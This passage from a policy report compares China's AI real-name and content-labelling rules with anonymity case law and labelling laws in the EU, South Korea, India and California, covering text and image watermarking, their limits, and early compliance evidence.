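Courts outside China would examine how identity checks burden ordinary speakers, as a South Korean court did when it struck down that country's real-name rule. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court overturned a fine on a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. It held that the First Amendment protects a writer's decision to stay anonymous. Ohio's law covered even true leaflets, though the state had argued that names help prevent fraud and libel.

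A law that made everyone identify themselves before using a chatbot would have the same fault on a larger scale. Very few users are planning a fraud. People use chatbots to draft political posts, ask about an illness or work out whether their employer has cheated them.

American law does accept narrower checks. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify visitors' ages. The court reasoned that the state may keep such material from children, and that the burden on adults was incidental to that aim. A state could try a similar argument for checks on tools that make realistic sexual images of real people. The argument would be much harder to make for a general chatbot, because the state has no comparable power to keep people from political writing.

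European law also protects anonymity, though not absolutely. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2021 that Austrian courts had violated an online newspaper's freedom of expression by ordering it to hand over data on people who had posted comments about politicians. The courts had failed to weigh the commenters' anonymity against the politicians' claims. German law goes further and requires online services to allow anonymous or pseudonymous use where technically possible and reasonable.

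A general real-name rule for AI would therefore probably fail in the United States and face serious challenges in Europe. Evidence from Korea suggests that even where the rule survived, it would do little to reduce abuse. Anyone could also switch to a foreign service that did not require a real name.

Checks that the person depicted has consented have better prospects. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The ban also covers general tools that foreseeably produce such images if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. According to the regulation's introduction, a service intended to make intimate images should have a way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown.

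This duty is stricter than China's consent prompt and does not restrict political speech. A live check like ByteDance's could meet part of it, but would not prove consent to a particular image.

To verify account holders as well, countries where a phone number cannot reliably be traced to a name would need a substitute for China's phone registration. EU governments are due to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. These let people prove a fact about themselves without handing over a whole document. Like China's national identity service, a wallet could confirm that a real person holds an account while the AI company keeps only a code. Law enforcement could then request the name in a particular case, ideally with a court order.

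### Four label laws

Content labels have spread further than provider registration or real-name rules. The table compares the labelling duties in four laws outside China. The EU and California both postponed part of theirs.

| Law | Start | What the provider does | What platforms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Marks AI audio, images, video and text so that machines can recognise them | No duty in this article |
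| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026, with a promise of at least a year without fines | Tells users that a service is generative AI, marks its output and makes realistic fakes recognisable | No separate duty |
| India's amended IT rules | 20 February 2026 | Adds a prominent label and, where feasible, lasting metadata to realistic audio and images | Large social networks ask users to declare AI content, check the answers and label it |
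| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026, moved from 1 January | Large providers put hidden data in images, video and audio, offer a visible label and supply a free detection tool | Large platforms must show origin data from 2027 |

AI generators on the EU market before August got four extra months to add machine-readable marks, while new ones had to comply at once (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

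India's rules are the most like China's. Both combine a visible label, metadata and a declaration by the uploader, and both involve the platform. An earlier Indian draft required the visible label to cover a tenth of the picture. The final version requires only that the label be prominent, which gives designers more freedom but makes compliance harder for inspectors to measure.

The EU divides labelling duties differently. Providers add the machine-readable mark, while organisations that use the tools must disclose deepfakes and AI text on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling of AI-generated content* (2026). Text that an editor has reviewed and takes responsibility for is exempt, and art and satire have a lighter duty. The AI Act also leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes,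 so someone who posts an AI video of a flood as a joke may have no duty to label it, whereas a Chinese user would.

Article 50 does not require platforms to look for the hidden mark and show it to viewers. A separate EU law requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks and lists marking deepfakes as one possible measure, but this leaves them more choice than Chinese platforms have. Walter Pasquarelli, a Cambridge researcher cited by Uuk, notes that providers will need to work with platforms to make the marks visible. Until they do, a provider can meet its duty to mark a video without viewers learning that it is AI-generated.

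### Watermarks that do not identify anyone

European practice relies more on watermarks than China's does, even for text. Anthropic has announced that future Claude models will produce watermarked text to comply with the AI Act. The method slightly influences the model's word choices so that software can later estimate the likelihood that Claude helped write a passage. It adds no hidden characters, and readers cannot see it.

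Unlike China's metadata, a pattern in word choice survives when someone pastes the text into a post, although heavy rewriting would weaken the pattern.

The watermark does not work on very short passages. Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice, put the threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Most scam messages are shorter than that, so a text such as "Mum, I've lost my phone, can you send money to this account?" would carry no usable mark.

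Claude's watermark also contains nothing that leads to a person, an organisation or a conversation. This protects privacy better than China's hidden label, because the watermark on a political essay does not reveal its author, but it also gives fraud investigators much less information.

Watermarks in pictures can also fail. Qian's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes attacks that use another model to reconstruct an image so that it looks the same but loses the hidden pattern. Strong compression can also remove the pattern. No country should expect its labels to survive a determined effort to remove them.

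### Early signs of compliance

Most of the evidence from Europe concerns what companies have promised. About 190 organisations had signed the voluntary code by the end of July, according to CADE Project's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Signing makes enforcement more predictable for them, because the European Commission intends to focus on whether signatories keep to the code. Instagram and TikTok also display AI labels.

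None of this evidence measures the rate of compliance. Companies that sign a voluntary code probably meant to comply anyway, and the makers of obscure face-swapping apps have little reason to sign. The grace period for older systems ended only on 2 December 2026, so any compliance figure from before then would leave out many of the tools in use.

European regulators could avoid the weakness of Beijing's 597 billion labels by regularly uploading test clips from the start and counting how many contain a readable mark and how many reach viewers with a notice.

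### How far labels could travel

The hidden record is the easiest part of China's labelling system to copy, because it needs no firewall or list of users' names and a few large companies make most of the popular tools. Other countries need a common format so that a platform in one can read a file made in another. China set one by decree for its own market. Elsewhere, C2PA's voluntary standard is the obvious candidate, and California's law points platforms towards origin data in widely used formats.

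Visible labels need more care in countries that protect political satire. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes. One objection was that the required notice on a parody would have filled the screen. China's minimum label size, 5 per cent of the shortest side, is much smaller. A US court might accept a small factual notice on a realistic advertisement more readily than on a joke about a candidate. A legislature could further reduce the risk of a similar ruling by requiring visible labels first for sales, fundraising and other appeals for money.

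Making platforms look for undeclared AI content would be the hardest part to transfer. Chinese platforms do it under pressure from repeated campaigns, and they wrongly accuse some writers and artists. A country with stronger courts could require platforms to give reasons for each notice and offer a quick appeal against mistaken ones. This would protect those people but make each check more expensive, so platforms might flag only the most obvious cases.

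Labels would probably fail against organised fraud in any country. The gang that posed as Shanghai police spoke to its victims in a private video call, and none of the four laws' platform duties clearly applies to such calls. No gang would choose a tool that labelled the officers' faces as fake. A bank could protect such victims, with or without a label on the video, by delaying large transfers to new accounts.
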